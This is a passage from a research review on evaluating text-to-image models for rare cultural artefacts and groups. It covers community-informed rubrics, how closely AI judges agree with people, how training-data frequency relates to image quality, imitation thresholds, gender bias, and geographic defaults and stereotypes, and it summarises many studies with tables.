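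A detailed checklist might make up for missing knowledge. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 27 people, including blind and low-vision people in the UK and people from the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. The team used what participants said to write yes-or-no criteria for six objects. A guide cane, for example, must have white sections and a tip, and must not look like a wooden walking stick. A picture passed only if it met every criterion.

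The team then generated 50 pictures of each object with five systems. A researcher and GPT-4o each checked the pictures against the criteria. For comparison, the last column of the table shows the agreement with the researcher that would result from rejecting every picture. All figures are percentages.

| Object | Passed by researcher | Passed by GPT-4o | Agreement | Agreement if all rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
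| Guide cane | 40 | 44 | 84 | 60 |
| Braille notetaker | 8 | 20 | 82 | 92 |
| Pallanguzhi, a board game | 18 | 12 | 78 | 82 |
| Mridangam, a drum | 10 | 21 | 84 | 90 |
| Kasavu saree | 12 | 21 | 88 | 88 |
| Chundan Vallam, a racing boat | 0 | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Because most of the pictures were wrong, rejecting every picture would have matched or exceeded GPT-4o's agreement of 78% to 88% for every object except the guide cane. GPT-4o passed 17% of the boat pictures, although none was correct, and only about a third of the drum pictures it passed were correct.

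GPT-4o was good at judging colour, agreeing with the researcher 98% of the time on whether a cane had white sections. It agreed 39% of the time on whether the dots on a notetaker formed valid braille, and 43% of the time on the shape of the boat's stern. Whether a rare object is depicted correctly often depends on such details. When the team asked GPT-4o to write its own criteria for a braille notetaker, the model included a visual display, which a blind user could not see.

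A model can also be trained on a community's own ratings. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes work with three organisations that represent blind and low-vision people in Kenya, people of short stature in Kenya, and little people in the United States. A representative of each rated up to 300 generated pictures, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a small model, Phi-4, on each person's ratings. The table shows how well different measures matched each person's ratings of new pictures. It uses Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that tends to give lower figures than the one used in CuRe.

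| Measure | Kenya, blind and low-vision | Kenya, short stature | US, little people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Question-answering check (VQ2) | 0.00 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| Best general measure (LLaVAScore) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Phi-4, untrained | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Phi-4, trained on the representative's ratings | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

When the untrained model was used as a filter, it kept 95% to 100% of the pictures, good or bad. The trained versions kept 69% to 90% of the good ones but only 20% to 50% of the bad ones. However, their advantage over LLaVAScore was not statistically significant, and a larger model might do better without special training.

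Newer judge models also rarely give low scores. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, as judges of 626 pictures of American and Chinese food, fashion and architecture. Five American and five Chinese raters also scored each picture on questions of taste. The two groups agreed about which culture each picture showed, but their scores were almost unrelated (correlation −0.12). The models rarely gave a 1 or 2 out of 5. Even on the 213 pictures that the American raters had scored 2 or lower on average, only 10% to 24% of the models' scores were that low.

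On the Chinese pictures, the models' scores differed from the Chinese average by 0.94 points and from the American average by 1.83. The closer match with Chinese ratings doesn't show expertise on China, because Lee and colleagues had chosen many pictures to divide the two groups, and a model that avoids low marks will score closer to the more generous group. Telling the models to answer as Americans closed only part of the gap. The study concerns taste rather than faithfulness, but it shows that agreement with "human ratings" means little unless one knows who the raters were.

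### Who decides what is right

CuRe, like many benchmarks, uses country as a proxy for culture. This makes raters easy to find but assumes that people of a given nationality have the relevant knowledge. The Chundan Vallam, for example, is a boat raced in Kerala, but a rater chosen for being Indian could come from any state. Johnson and colleagues held separate workshops for Kerala and Tamil Nadu because people in one state are less likely to know the other's objects. Blind people in the UK also share objects and experiences that most of their compatriots don't.

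With three raters per picture, one misunderstanding can change the result. A system given the name of the Hardangerbunad, a traditional Norwegian costume, drew a landscape with fjords. One Norwegian rated it 1 out of 5. Another rated it 5, explaining that it showed Norway's heritage, though not a costume. The high score makes some sense, since the question was whether one could find the thing in Norway. The picture for pabellón criollo, a Venezuelan dish, showed a pavilion, and the scores were again 1 and 5.

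More raters would help, but they may be hard to find. Researchers usually validate a measure by collecting many human ratings and checking whether the measure ranks good pictures above bad ones. Johnson, Hamna and colleagues (2025), in *To Make Text-to-Image Models that Work for Marginalized Communities*, argue from two case studies that this method fails for the long tail. Only people who know a rare object can give useful ratings of it, so researchers can't just hire more of the general public.

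The other problem the position paper describes, "shades of bad", is that nearly all the generated pictures may be wrong. The Chundan Vallam is an extreme case. None of its 50 pictures is correct, so nobody can use them to test whether a measure recognises a correct one. Real photographs could serve as correct examples, but a measure might then learn to tell photographs from generated pictures instead of correct pictures from incorrect ones.

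Even well-informed participants in the workshops on the six objects disagreed about a third of the pictures. Some accepted a guide cane with red reflective tape and others didn't, so the researchers left tape out of the criteria. Keeping only the criteria everyone accepts makes a checklist easier to apply, but it can favour the majority's version of a culture. For each of the three disability organisations, the researchers instead relied on one representative, who had first agreed with other members on what good pictures looked like. That gives the community a say, but when the Kenyan representative for blind and low-vision people rated some pictures twice, the agreement between the two rounds was only 0.54, where 1 is perfect.

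People sometimes prefer one accurate picture over another. Braille notetakers come with either a braille keyboard or an ordinary one, and blind participants preferred pictures of the braille version because it shows a culture of touch. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025) argues that existing measures reduce representation to whether a picture shows a recognisable, factually correct object, and that communities should help define good representation. Community input makes sense for deciding how people want to be shown, but preferences don't make a picture of a bank a correct response to the prompt "banku".

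### What an open prompt should show

Any picture of a beach is correct for the prompt "a beach", so diversity has to be measured across a whole set of pictures. This requires a reference distribution, which lists the share of pictures that each country or group should have. Those shares could be based on the world's population, where beaches are, or the user's country.

The choice can matter more than the pictures. Imagine a world with three countries, where a model's 100 pictures of beaches show country A 10 times, B 40 times and C 50 times. If $g_i$ and $r_i$ are the numbers of pictures that country $i$ has and ought to have, the number one would need to replace is

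$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |g_i-r_i|$$

| Reference distribution | A | B | C | Pictures to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 60 | 30 | 10 | 50 |
| Location of beaches (A has no coast) | 0 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| User's country, for a user in A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| User's country, for a user in C | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

By the location of beaches, the model is nearly unbiased. By population, half its pictures are wrong.

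Weighting countries by population counts every person equally, but it would require pictures of beaches from countries without a coast. Using the user's own country is often most helpful for someone who wants a picture of an ordinary kitchen, but the system has to know or guess where the user is, and people would see little of the rest of the world. Matching how often things occur in the real world comes closest to accuracy, but the figures are often missing, as Basu and colleagues found with jewellery.

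For pictures of people, the choice of groups to count also matters. A set in which half the people are women and half are over 60 may look balanced but contain no women over 60. *Multi-Group Proportional Representations for Text-to-Image Models* proposes a way to measure combinations of characteristics, such as age and gender.

Matching real-world frequencies can also conflict with what a community wants. The Kenyan organisation for blind and low-vision people wanted pictures of blind students at school and blind adults in careers, to counter the belief that educating blind children is pointless. If few blind people in Kenya have these opportunities, pictures that matched the statistics would rarely show such scenes.

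## How well concept frequency predicts image quality

If rarity causes errors, a model should draw common concepts better than rare ones. Researchers have tested this by counting concepts in public training data and grading the pictures that models produce. Quality tends to rise with frequency, but the relationship is clear for some subjects and barely present for others. Nearly all of these studies compare different concepts within already trained models, and common concepts may be easier to draw for other reasons too.

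### The log-linear trend

The broadest test covers 24 image generators. Udandarao and colleagues used prompts from eight existing test sets, with four pictures per prompt. They compared the pictures' scores with how often the concepts in the prompts appear in LAION-Aesthetics, counting only pairs in which both the caption and the image contain the concept. Each tenfold increase in frequency came with roughly the same rise in the average score. This is a log-linear trend:

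$$Q(n)=a+b\log_{10}n$$

Here $n$ is the number of image-caption pairs that show the concept, $Q(n)$ is the quality score, $a$ is a constant, and $b$ is the gain for each tenfold increase. The table shows what this trend would mean for a concept with 1,000 images, using an invented value of 5 points for $b$.

| Images of the concept | Images added to the first 1,000 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
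| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 999,000 | 15 |

Collecting ten times as many images of every concept would raise each score by 5 points and leave the gaps between concepts unchanged. A concept that started with 1,000 images would still be 15 points behind one that started with a million. Adding the same number of images to each concept would help rare concepts far more. A thousand extra images would add 1.5 points to the concept with 1,000 images and about 0.002 points to the one with a million.

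These figures rest on the assumption that a rare concept would move along the trend line if it had more images. The study didn't test this, because it compared concepts that already differed in frequency. Most of the 24 generators are versions of Stable Diffusion or models built on it, so they don't amount to 24 independent tests. The prompts mostly name common things, so we can infer little from the trend about the rarest concepts.

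### Attractive or accurate

The main results for generators use an aesthetic score, an automatic estimate of how attractive a picture looks. This score doesn't measure whether the picture matches the prompt, so an elegant picture of a bank would score well even if the prompt was "banku".

The choice of dataset may also explain part of the trend. LAION-Aesthetics contains images that scored well for attractiveness, so photogenic subjects are overrepresented in it. Generated pictures of those subjects may get high aesthetic scores whether or not their frequency helped the model learn them.

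Udandarao and colleagues found a similar trend with CLIP scores, which come closer to measuring accuracy but are less reliable for rare concepts. Human ratings would avoid this problem. The team used some ratings from an earlier benchmark, but acknowledges that these did not follow the trend consistently.

The paper therefore includes its own small study of whether Stable Diffusion 1.4 could draw public figures. From about 10,000 people whose names appear in LAION-Aesthetics captions, the team picked 360 with widely differing frequencies and generated a headshot of each. Six volunteers compared the headshots with reference photographs and judged whether each was accurate ("yes", "somewhat" or "no"). The scores again rose roughly in line with the logarithm of frequency.

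This is the study's best evidence on generators, because the volunteers judged whether the picture showed the right person. But it covers only one model and one kind of subject, and 90% of the pictures had only one judge each.

### What recognition models add

The same study has more detailed results for CLIP models, which recognise pictures instead of drawing them. The table shows the average percentage of test pictures that the models classified correctly, grouped by how often each concept appears in the training data. The first three columns of results are for models with the ViT-B-16 network design, and the last is for a model with a larger one, ViT-L-14.

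| Pairs showing the concept | CC-3M | CC-12M | LAION-400M | LAION-400M, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3 | 16.5 | 51.8 | 60.4 |
| 1 to 10 | 12.0 | 25.6 | 52.1 | 58.9 |
| 10 to 100 | 17.2 | 32.1 | 57.1 | 62.4 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 27.5 | 45.7 | 61.3 | 67.6 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 39.2 | 57.1 | 70.7 | 76.7 |

Accuracy rises down almost every column, but the differences across each row are just as large. A concept with a few hundred pairs does far better in LAION-400M than in CC-3M, so its own count cannot be the only factor. Pictures of related things probably help. For example, pictures of other terriers might help a model recognise a Scottish terrier. The small-network experiments suggested the opposite, because common classes crowded out rare ones, but those networks learned to generate pictures and had no captions.

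The top row also shows how rough the counts are. Models trained on LAION-400M correctly classified more than half of the pictures of concepts that were counted as never appearing in it. The count probably missed many examples, because the team set its image tagger to avoid false matches even if that meant overlooking real ones.

Udandarao and colleagues checked whether the trend arises simply because common concepts have more training images that look like the test images. They used a model trained on 150 million LAION images, after the 50 million most similar to the test images had been removed. Accuracy fell substantially, but common concepts still did better. The trend also held for a model trained on 30 million artificial image-caption pairs with a different mix of concepts.

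These checks make near-copies of the test pictures an unlikely explanation, at least for recognition. They don't control for other differences between common and rare concepts. For example, a pizza is easier to tell from other foods than one warbler is from another, regardless of how many photographs of each the model has seen.

### The 290 rarest concepts

Udandarao and colleagues built a test called "Let It Wag!" from the rarest concepts on their list. It has 130,000 photographs of 290 concepts. Half of the concepts have fewer than 98 matching pairs in LAION-400M. Many are bird species, aircraft models or plants, but the test also includes eels, ladles and Scottish terriers. These last three are well known, which is another sign that the counts are too low.

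To test generation, the researchers took the 25 rarest concepts and 25 of the most frequent, and used three models to generate pictures of them. They then used the image encoder DINOv2 to compare each picture with a gallery of real photographs, 100 per concept. A picture passed if the closest photograph showed the right concept. The table gives the difference in pass rates between common and rare concepts, in percentage points. The second column uses an easier test, in which a picture passed if any of the five closest photographs showed the right concept.

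| Model | Closest photograph | Any of the five closest |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 11.0 | 10.4 |
| Dreamlike Photoreal | 8.0 | 9.4 |

The gap is largest for Stable Diffusion XL, the newest of the three. The results give only the size of each model's gap, so Stable Diffusion XL may have drawn rare concepts as well as the others did and common ones better.

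Some of the gap may come from the grading, because the encoder has to distinguish between similar birds and may fail even when the picture is right. But some errors are visible in the pictures. The models failed to draw a recognisable ocarina, a small wind instrument, and produced the wrong subject for the chuck-will's-widow, a North American bird. They often drew only part of an aircraft, or the wrong aircraft model.

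How well a model handles rare concepts depends on its size as well as on how often those concepts appear in the training data. Among CLIP models trained on the same two billion LAION image-text pairs, the smallest classified 44.2% of the "Let It Wag!" photographs correctly and the largest 63.5%. On ImageNet, the figures were 70.2% and 80.1%. The gap between the two tests was about 26 percentage points for the smallest model and 17 for the largest. This comparison covers only classification, so it does not show whether larger image generators benefit in the same way.

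### Cultural artefacts

For cultural subjects, the strength of the link between concept frequency and image quality depends on the category. Rege and colleagues counted how often the names of their 300 artefacts appear in the captions used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, then compared the counts with raters' judgements of how likely it was that a picture showed the named artefact. The table gives the rank correlation for each category of 50 artefacts.

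| Category | SD 1.5 | SD 3.5 Large | FLUX.1 [dev] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Celebrations | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Fashion | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| People | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Architecture | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Art | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

With 50 items, a correlation below about 0.28 could easily be due to chance. For two of the three systems, the correlation for people is too weak to distinguish from zero, although Rege and colleagues describe it as large.

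They suspect that art and architecture show no link because so many of these artefacts hardly appear in the captions. Ranking a fresco with three mentions above one with two is almost meaningless. A particular fresco or monument also has one exact appearance, while a noodle dish can vary a lot and still be right. If nearly all the pictures of frescoes are wrong, their ratings will vary little with frequency. So the near-zero correlations don't show that training images are irrelevant to art.

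In another comparison, across all 300 artefacts, the number of mentions correlated more strongly with the generated pictures' similarity to real photographs, at 0.42 to 0.64 depending on the system and the image encoder. But pooling the categories can inflate the correlation. If dishes are both mentioned more often and easier to draw than frescoes, a correlation will appear even if frequency makes no difference within either group.

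Ji and Adar found almost no relationship between picture quality and the number of photographs of a topic on Wikimedia Commons, but this is weak evidence against a link between frequency and quality. They left out topics with fewer than 30 photographs and those with more than 6,000 Wikipedia views a month, and a trend is harder to detect without the rarest and most popular topics. Their prompts also included a sentence from Wikipedia describing the topic. The prompt for gujia, an Indian pastry, said that it was sweet and deep-fried, which could help a model draw it even if the name was rare in the training data.

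In their test, Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew specific species, dishes, buildings and artworks poorly. A language model wrote multiple-choice questions about each topic's visible features, and GPT-4o answered them by looking at a picture. It got 35% right with generated pictures and 69% with real photographs.

### Have newer systems fixed this?

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1 [dev], both from 2024, still had trouble with rare artefacts. When Rege and colleagues' raters judged whether pictures showed the named artefact, Stable Diffusion 3.5 averaged 2.53 out of 5, FLUX 2.25 and the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5 2.18. FLUX gave Bayt al-Suhaymi, a historic house in Cairo, so many domes that one rater thought it looked more like a mosque. The models drew some rare subjects well, though. Raters gave Stable Diffusion 3.5's picture of Hmong textile art from Vietnam 5 out of 5 for how likely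 they were to find such a thing in their country.

The developers of the two newer systems have not released their training data, so the counts from Stable Diffusion 1.5's data are only a stand-in. These counts still predict the newer systems' results for food and celebrations fairly well. This may be because the newer datasets have a similar long tail, or because the same artefacts are hard to draw for reasons unrelated to frequency.

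Safety filters make named people harder to test in commercial systems, because a refusal doesn't show what the model has learned. DALL-E 3 produced pictures for about a third of Rege and colleagues' prompts for famous people, compared with 79% of those for artworks.

These results may not hold for the systems of late 2026, such as OpenAI's Images 2.6. Outside researchers could repeat the comparison without those systems' training data, since it needs only the public LAION counts, the generated pictures and people who know the artefacts.

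### How many images it takes to imitate a face or style

A log-linear trend has no point at which a model suddenly succeeds, but Verma and colleagues looked for such a point in three versions of Stable Diffusion. They compiled four lists of 400 names each: celebrities, politicians, classical artists and modern artists. For each name, they estimated how many training images actually showed the person or style and generated 1,000 pictures. They used specialised face and style encoders to compare the generated pictures with the training images.

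Verma and colleagues ordered the names from rarest to most common and used an algorithm to find the first point where the average similarity changed sharply. They call the number of images at that point the imitation threshold.

| List | SD 1.1 and 1.5 | SD 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 364 | 527 |
| Politicians | 234 | 369 |
| Classical art styles | 112 | 185 |
| Modern art styles | 198 | 241 |

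The summary figure of 200 to 600 images is a little too high for some art styles. Celebrities may need more images than politicians because they more often appear alongside other people. Among people with fewer than 1,000 images, politicians appeared alone in about twice as many pictures as celebrities did.

Comparing a person's image count with the threshold doesn't always predict how well the model draws them. Cacee Cobb has 706 images in the training data, well above the threshold for celebrities, but the model drew her poorly. She is alone in only six of them, so the model may not have learned which face goes with the name. The model drew a good likeness of the actor Thandiwe Newton, although only 172 images, fewer than the threshold, use that spelling of her name. Another 12,177 use an earlier spelling, "Thandie".

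People's judgements broadly agreed with the thresholds. Fifteen participants rated pictures of 40 celebrities, half above the threshold and half below, and the threshold correctly predicted 82.5% of the results. For 20 art styles judged by one art expert, it correctly predicted 95%. These results support a difference between rare and common names, but not necessarily the exact thresholds. If most of the chosen names were far from the threshold, a somewhat different threshold would have predicted the results equally well.

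The threshold may also be less abrupt than the word suggests. Verma and colleagues report a jump in the data, which the algorithm is designed to detect. But the algorithm can also mark a point on a steady slope, such as a log-linear trend.

Treating the threshold as causal assumes that the model's results for a celebrity with 300 training images show how well it would have drawn another celebrity if trained on 300 images of that person. It also assumes that every image contributes equally to the model's learning, which Cobb's case contradicts. The direct test would be to train the same model several times with different numbers of images of one person, which Verma and colleagues estimate would cost about $10 million for someone with 100,000 images.

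### How much of a model's gender bias the data explains

Frequency can also affect what a model adds when a prompt leaves details out. If most training pictures of sailors show men, a model asked for a sailor will probably draw a man. Girrbach and colleagues tested how closely generated pictures match training pictures in this respect, using 3,710 words for roles and traits, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner".

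For each word, they took the LAION-400M images whose captions contained it and that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share showing women. They then used simple prompts, such as "A picture of a sailor", to generate 100 pictures per word with each of Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, 742,000 in total. They kept only the generated pictures that showed one person whose gender a vision model could label. For words that appeared at least 100 times in the dataset, they compared the share of women in these pictures with the share in the LAION-400M images.

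The shares in the data explained 64% of the variation between words for Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 63% for version 1.4. For a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M itself, the figure ranged from 57% to 71%, depending on which photographs of people the researchers used. The figure was lower for a word list with more adjectives and other general words. The headline range of 60% to 70% is therefore specific to these models, words and pictures.

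A model can exaggerate the differences in its training data even when the data explain a high percentage of the variation in its output. Suppose that women appear in 40%, 50% and 60% of the training images for three jobs. If one model draws women at those same rates and another draws them 10%, 50% and 90% of the time, the data explain 100% of the variation in both cases, because both sets of results fit a straight line perfectly. Yet the second model greatly exaggerates the differences between the jobs.

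Some of the unexplained third is noise, because each share is estimated from a limited number of pictures. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that indirect associations could also contribute, since a word that seldom appears with women might often appear with other words that do. Some of the gap could also come from using LAION-400M as a stand-in for the training data, because the Stable Diffusion models were trained on parts of the larger LAION-5B.

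The explained part of the bias is also a correlation. Both models use a text encoder that OpenAI trained on a different collection of web data, which probably contains many of the same associations. Some of the bias could have come from the encoder rather than the LAION images. Retraining a model on rebalanced data would be a stronger test, and Girrbach and colleagues recommend such experiments for race and ethnicity.

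The study's results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who were not white. If a word has 100 suitable images and a group makes up 2% of them, only two images can be used to measure the association. So the study doesn't show whether the data causes racial bias in these models.

### Do models exaggerate the bias in their data?

To test whether Stable Diffusion exaggerates the bias in its training data, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared gender bias across occupations in LAION and in the generated pictures. The model at first seemed to amplify the bias considerably, but they concluded that much of the difference arose because training captions often state a person's gender, while the test prompts did not.

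An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a dataset has 1,000 pictures of nurses:

| Caption | Pictures | Women | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| "nurse" | 700 | 630 | 90% |
| "male nurse" or "female nurse" | 300 | 120 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 750 | 75% |

People may write "male nurse" because they find male nurses unusual, so men appear more often in pictures whose captions state a gender. A model that perfectly copies the pictures captioned only "nurse" will draw women 90% of the time for that prompt. This seems to raise the share of women by 15 percentage points when compared with all the nurse pictures, but it is the same share as in the pictures whose captions match the prompt.

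When Seshadri and colleagues accounted for such differences between captions and prompts, the amplification fell sharply. This makes it less likely that training itself greatly exaggerates gender bias, though guidance could still add some. The same differences may explain part of the variation that Girrbach and colleagues left unexplained, because they counted captions with and without gendered words together.

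The correction changes where the bias comes from, but someone who asks for a nurse in this example still gets a picture of a woman nine times out of ten.

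## Cultural defaults, errors and stereotypes in generated images

Most of the evidence on cultural bias comes from asking people who know the countries concerned, because far fewer people can recognise a Greek kitchen or a correctly made Brazilian pastry than can see whether a pictured nurse is a woman.

### Which places appear by default

*Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models* (Basu, Babu and Pruthi, 2023) is an early survey that tested two systems from 2022, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. In it, 540 people in 27 countries each rated 80 pictures of ten common things: cities, beaches, houses, festivals, roads, dresses, flags, parks, weddings and kitchens. Half the pictures came from prompts without a country, such as "high definition image of a house", and half from prompts that named the participant's own country, such as "high definition image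 of a typical house in Japan". Participants rated how well each picture reflected their own surroundings, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (to a great extent). The table shows the average ratings for both systems together.

| Participants' country | No country in prompt | Country in prompt |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.35 | 3.54 |
| India | 3.24 | 3.74 |
| Canada | 2.82 | 3.62 |
| South Africa | 2.74 | 3.25 |
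| Mexico | 2.59 | 3.83 |
| Japan | 1.95 | 3.55 |
| Greece | 1.94 | 3.43 |
| Average of all 27 | 2.39 | 3.49 |

When the prompt didn't include a country, only the United States and India scored above 3. Participants in the United States and Canada gave DALL-E 2's pictures of houses an average score of 3.95, compared with 2.09 from all other participants.

The same few countries got the highest scores, which is better evidence of bias than the low overall average. Each participant saw only two default pictures of a house from each system, and no two houses can resemble those of 27 countries. Even a model that drew the world's houses in fair proportion would get low scores from most people.

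Naming the country in the prompt raised the scores by 1.44 points for DALL-E 2 and 0.75 for Stable Diffusion, so both systems could draw more of the world than they did by default. Other differences may explain some of the gain, since only the prompts with a country included the word "typical". Participants also found the pictures from those prompts more realistic, and said that realism had moderately influenced their ratings. Naming the country was bound to help with flags, because a flag can match only one country.

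Countries with larger populations tended to score higher on the default pictures (a correlation of 0.64), while income per person was almost uncorrelated with the scores (−0.03). But most of the 27 countries are fairly rich. Basu, Babu and Pruthi tried to recruit people in 88 countries and got one response from Pakistan, two from Nigeria and none from Ethiopia. South Africa was the only African country with enough participants to include.

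*Beyond Aesthetics* (Kannen, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the CUBE benchmark and its quality-weighted diversity score, mentioned earlier, measured defaults by identifying what the pictures showed. The team gave four models prompts that named only a type of thing, such as "Image of monuments", and generated pictures in batches of eight. AI tools then matched each picture to the most similar item in a list of about 300,000 dishes, landmarks, artworks and garments, and recorded that item's country and continent.

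The paper reports diversity as a fraction of the highest possible score. The table shows that fraction multiplied by eight, which gives the effective number of countries or continents per batch. A batch with four pictures from each of two countries would count as two countries.

| Model | Food: countries (continents) | Landmarks: countries (continents) | Art and clothing: countries (continents) |
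|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 2 | 4.7 (2.6) | 4.0 (1.4) | 3.4 (1.8) |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 4.2 (1.8) | 5.2 (2.2) | 2.3 (1.1) |
| Playground | 4.1 (1.9) | 2.7 (1.8) | 3.0 (1.4) |
| Realistic Vision | 4.1 (2.2) | 4.2 (2.0) | 1.8 (1.3) |

In a typical batch, almost all the art and clothing in Stable Diffusion XL's pictures came from one continent. No model produced the most varied pictures in all three categories, so variety depends on the model as well as the subject. Matching pictures to countries could also add errors, because a tool that can't recognize banku may assign a picture of this dumpling to a country with a better-known one.

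### Errors on named dishes, buildings and clothes

For a separate test of accuracy, Kannen and colleagues chose 1,000 artefacts from eight countries. They favoured locally popular items, judged by the number of Google results for a user in each country. Three raters per country scored how well pictures from Google's Imagen 2 and Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) matched the named item, on a scale of 1 to 5.

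| Country | Food, Imagen 2 | Food, SDXL | Landmarks, Imagen 2 | Landmarks, SDXL | Art and clothing, Imagen 2 | Art and clothing, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| France | 3.1 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| India | 2.8 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Italy | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Turkey | 2.2 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
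| Japan | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Brazil | 1.9 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Nigeria | 2.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

Food scored lowest, averaging about 2.6 for Imagen 2 and 2.3 for SDXL, and Brazilian food scored lowest of all. Kannen and colleagues emphasise the low scores for Brazil, Turkey and Nigeria, which they group with the Global South. But Japan scored about as low as Brazil and Nigeria, and India scored slightly higher than Italy on average. Japanese raters may be stricter, since they also gave low marks for realism.

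The models often produced pictures that fit the country but did not show the requested item, such as a particular dish. Before scoring a picture, raters said whether it showed something one might see in their country. Nigerian raters said yes to 86% of SDXL's pictures, yet those pictures averaged only about 2 out of 5 for matching the requested item.

Raters agreed with one another much more in some countries than in others. Agreement about the match was 0.58 in India but 0.09 in France, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. France's figure may be low partly because its scores varied little, since this measure falls when most pictures get similar scores.

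In *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens*, Bayramli, Suleymanzade and colleagues (2025) tested three models on 50 buildings, 50 garments and 50 dishes from each of ten countries. Raters saw each generated picture next to three real photographs and judged how closely it resembled the photographs, how well it matched the prompt and how realistic it was.

For architecture, food and clothing, FLUX.1 [dev]'s pictures of American and British subjects matched their prompts best. The lowest average scores in each category, out of 5, were 2.28 for Azerbaijani architecture, 1.55 for South Korean food and 1.54 for Ethiopian clothing.

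When raters compared the generated pictures with photographs, Ethiopia ranked fifth out of ten countries for buildings with every model, but ninth or last for clothing. This would make sense if travellers often photograph a country's famous buildings but seldom label what people there wear, though the study didn't examine the training data.

Bayramli and colleagues conclude that the models do better on well-represented countries, but China doesn't fit this pattern. They counted China as well represented because of its rank in an index of political and economic power in Asia, but it came last in all three categories with SDXL. The country comparisons are also rough, because each country had only three raters. They recruited the Ethiopian, Azerbaijani, Pakistani, Indonesian and South Korean raters through universities, and the rest through a paid survey site.

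### What a prompt leaves unsaid

A picture can include everything in the prompt and still look wrong to people from the culture it shows, for example if a Hindu wedding has no sacred fire. Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) studied such expectations in *CulturalFrames*, using 983 prompts about greetings, etiquette, religion, family life and important dates in ten countries. One prompt asked for grandchildren touching their grandfather's feet at an Indian temple. Four models produced 3,637 pictures, and three people from the relevant country rated each one. If a picture didn't fully match the prompt, raters said whether the problem was something the prompt stated, something it only implied, or both.

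Raters gave less than full marks 44% of the time. The paper's abstract says the pictures missed stated expectations 68% of the time and unstated ones 49% of the time, but these percentages cover only the imperfect ratings. Across all ratings, raters reported a problem with a stated expectation in about 30% of cases and with an unstated one in about 22%. Both figures include the roughly 8% of cases where raters reported both kinds of problem.

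The two commercial models matched the prompts better than the two open ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, OpenAI's GPT-Image scored 0.85 and Google's Imagen 3 scored 0.79, compared with 0.66 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 0.63 for FLUX.1 [dev]. These averages cover only the prompts for which all four models produced a picture. Imagen 3's safety filter blocked 290 prompts, mostly because they involved children, so the scores may leave out some of the family scenes that matter most in a test of customs.

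Complaints also differed by country. In Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil, about two-thirds of comments were about something the prompt had stated. Japanese and Iranian raters mostly pointed to things the prompt hadn't mentioned, such as missing rituals, clothing or local settings. The models may know less about Japanese and Iranian customs, or people there may expect more detail. It is hard to tell which, because each country had its own prompts and raters.

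### Realistic pictures with little variety

Even for ordinary subjects, accuracy and variety can differ. In their 2026 study of training data, Basu and colleagues also used Stable Diffusion 1.3 to generate 250 pictures of each of 20 everyday subjects for each country, with prompts such as "photo of a car in India". They compared the results with photographs from the model's training data. To keep the comparison fair, they used only photographs with captions about as short as the prompts.

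The photographs were 2.7 times as diverse as the generated pictures, as measured by the Vendi score. Precision was moderate to high, but recall was close to zero. Typical generated pictures therefore looked plausible, but together they covered very little of what the photographs showed.

Near-zero recall is less extreme than it sounds because the measure becomes stricter when generated pictures are very similar. A photograph counts as covered if it is about as close to a generated picture as that picture's nearest neighbours among the other generated ones, so few photographs qualify when those neighbours are very close. The ratio of 2.7 also includes differences in background. Web photographs show cars in many settings, while the model often produced close-ups, so the generated cars may vary more than the ratio suggests.

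The generated pictures of Indian cars tended to show old, dilapidated vehicles, although the photographs showed a wide range. Basu and colleagues saw much less of this in the pictures of American cars. They looked through the pictures but didn't count the old cars, so the size of the difference is unknown.

### Stereotypes of nationalities

In *ViSAGe*, Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024) counted stereotypes in generated pictures using a list drawn from SeeGULL, a collection of stereotypes about people from different countries. They kept 385 attributes that a picture can show, such as "sombrero" or "poor", and dropped ones like "kind". They then generated 15 pictures of people from each of 135 nationalities with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Raters marked which attributes they could see in each picture, choosing from stereotypes of that nationality and an equal number of random attributes from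 the list.

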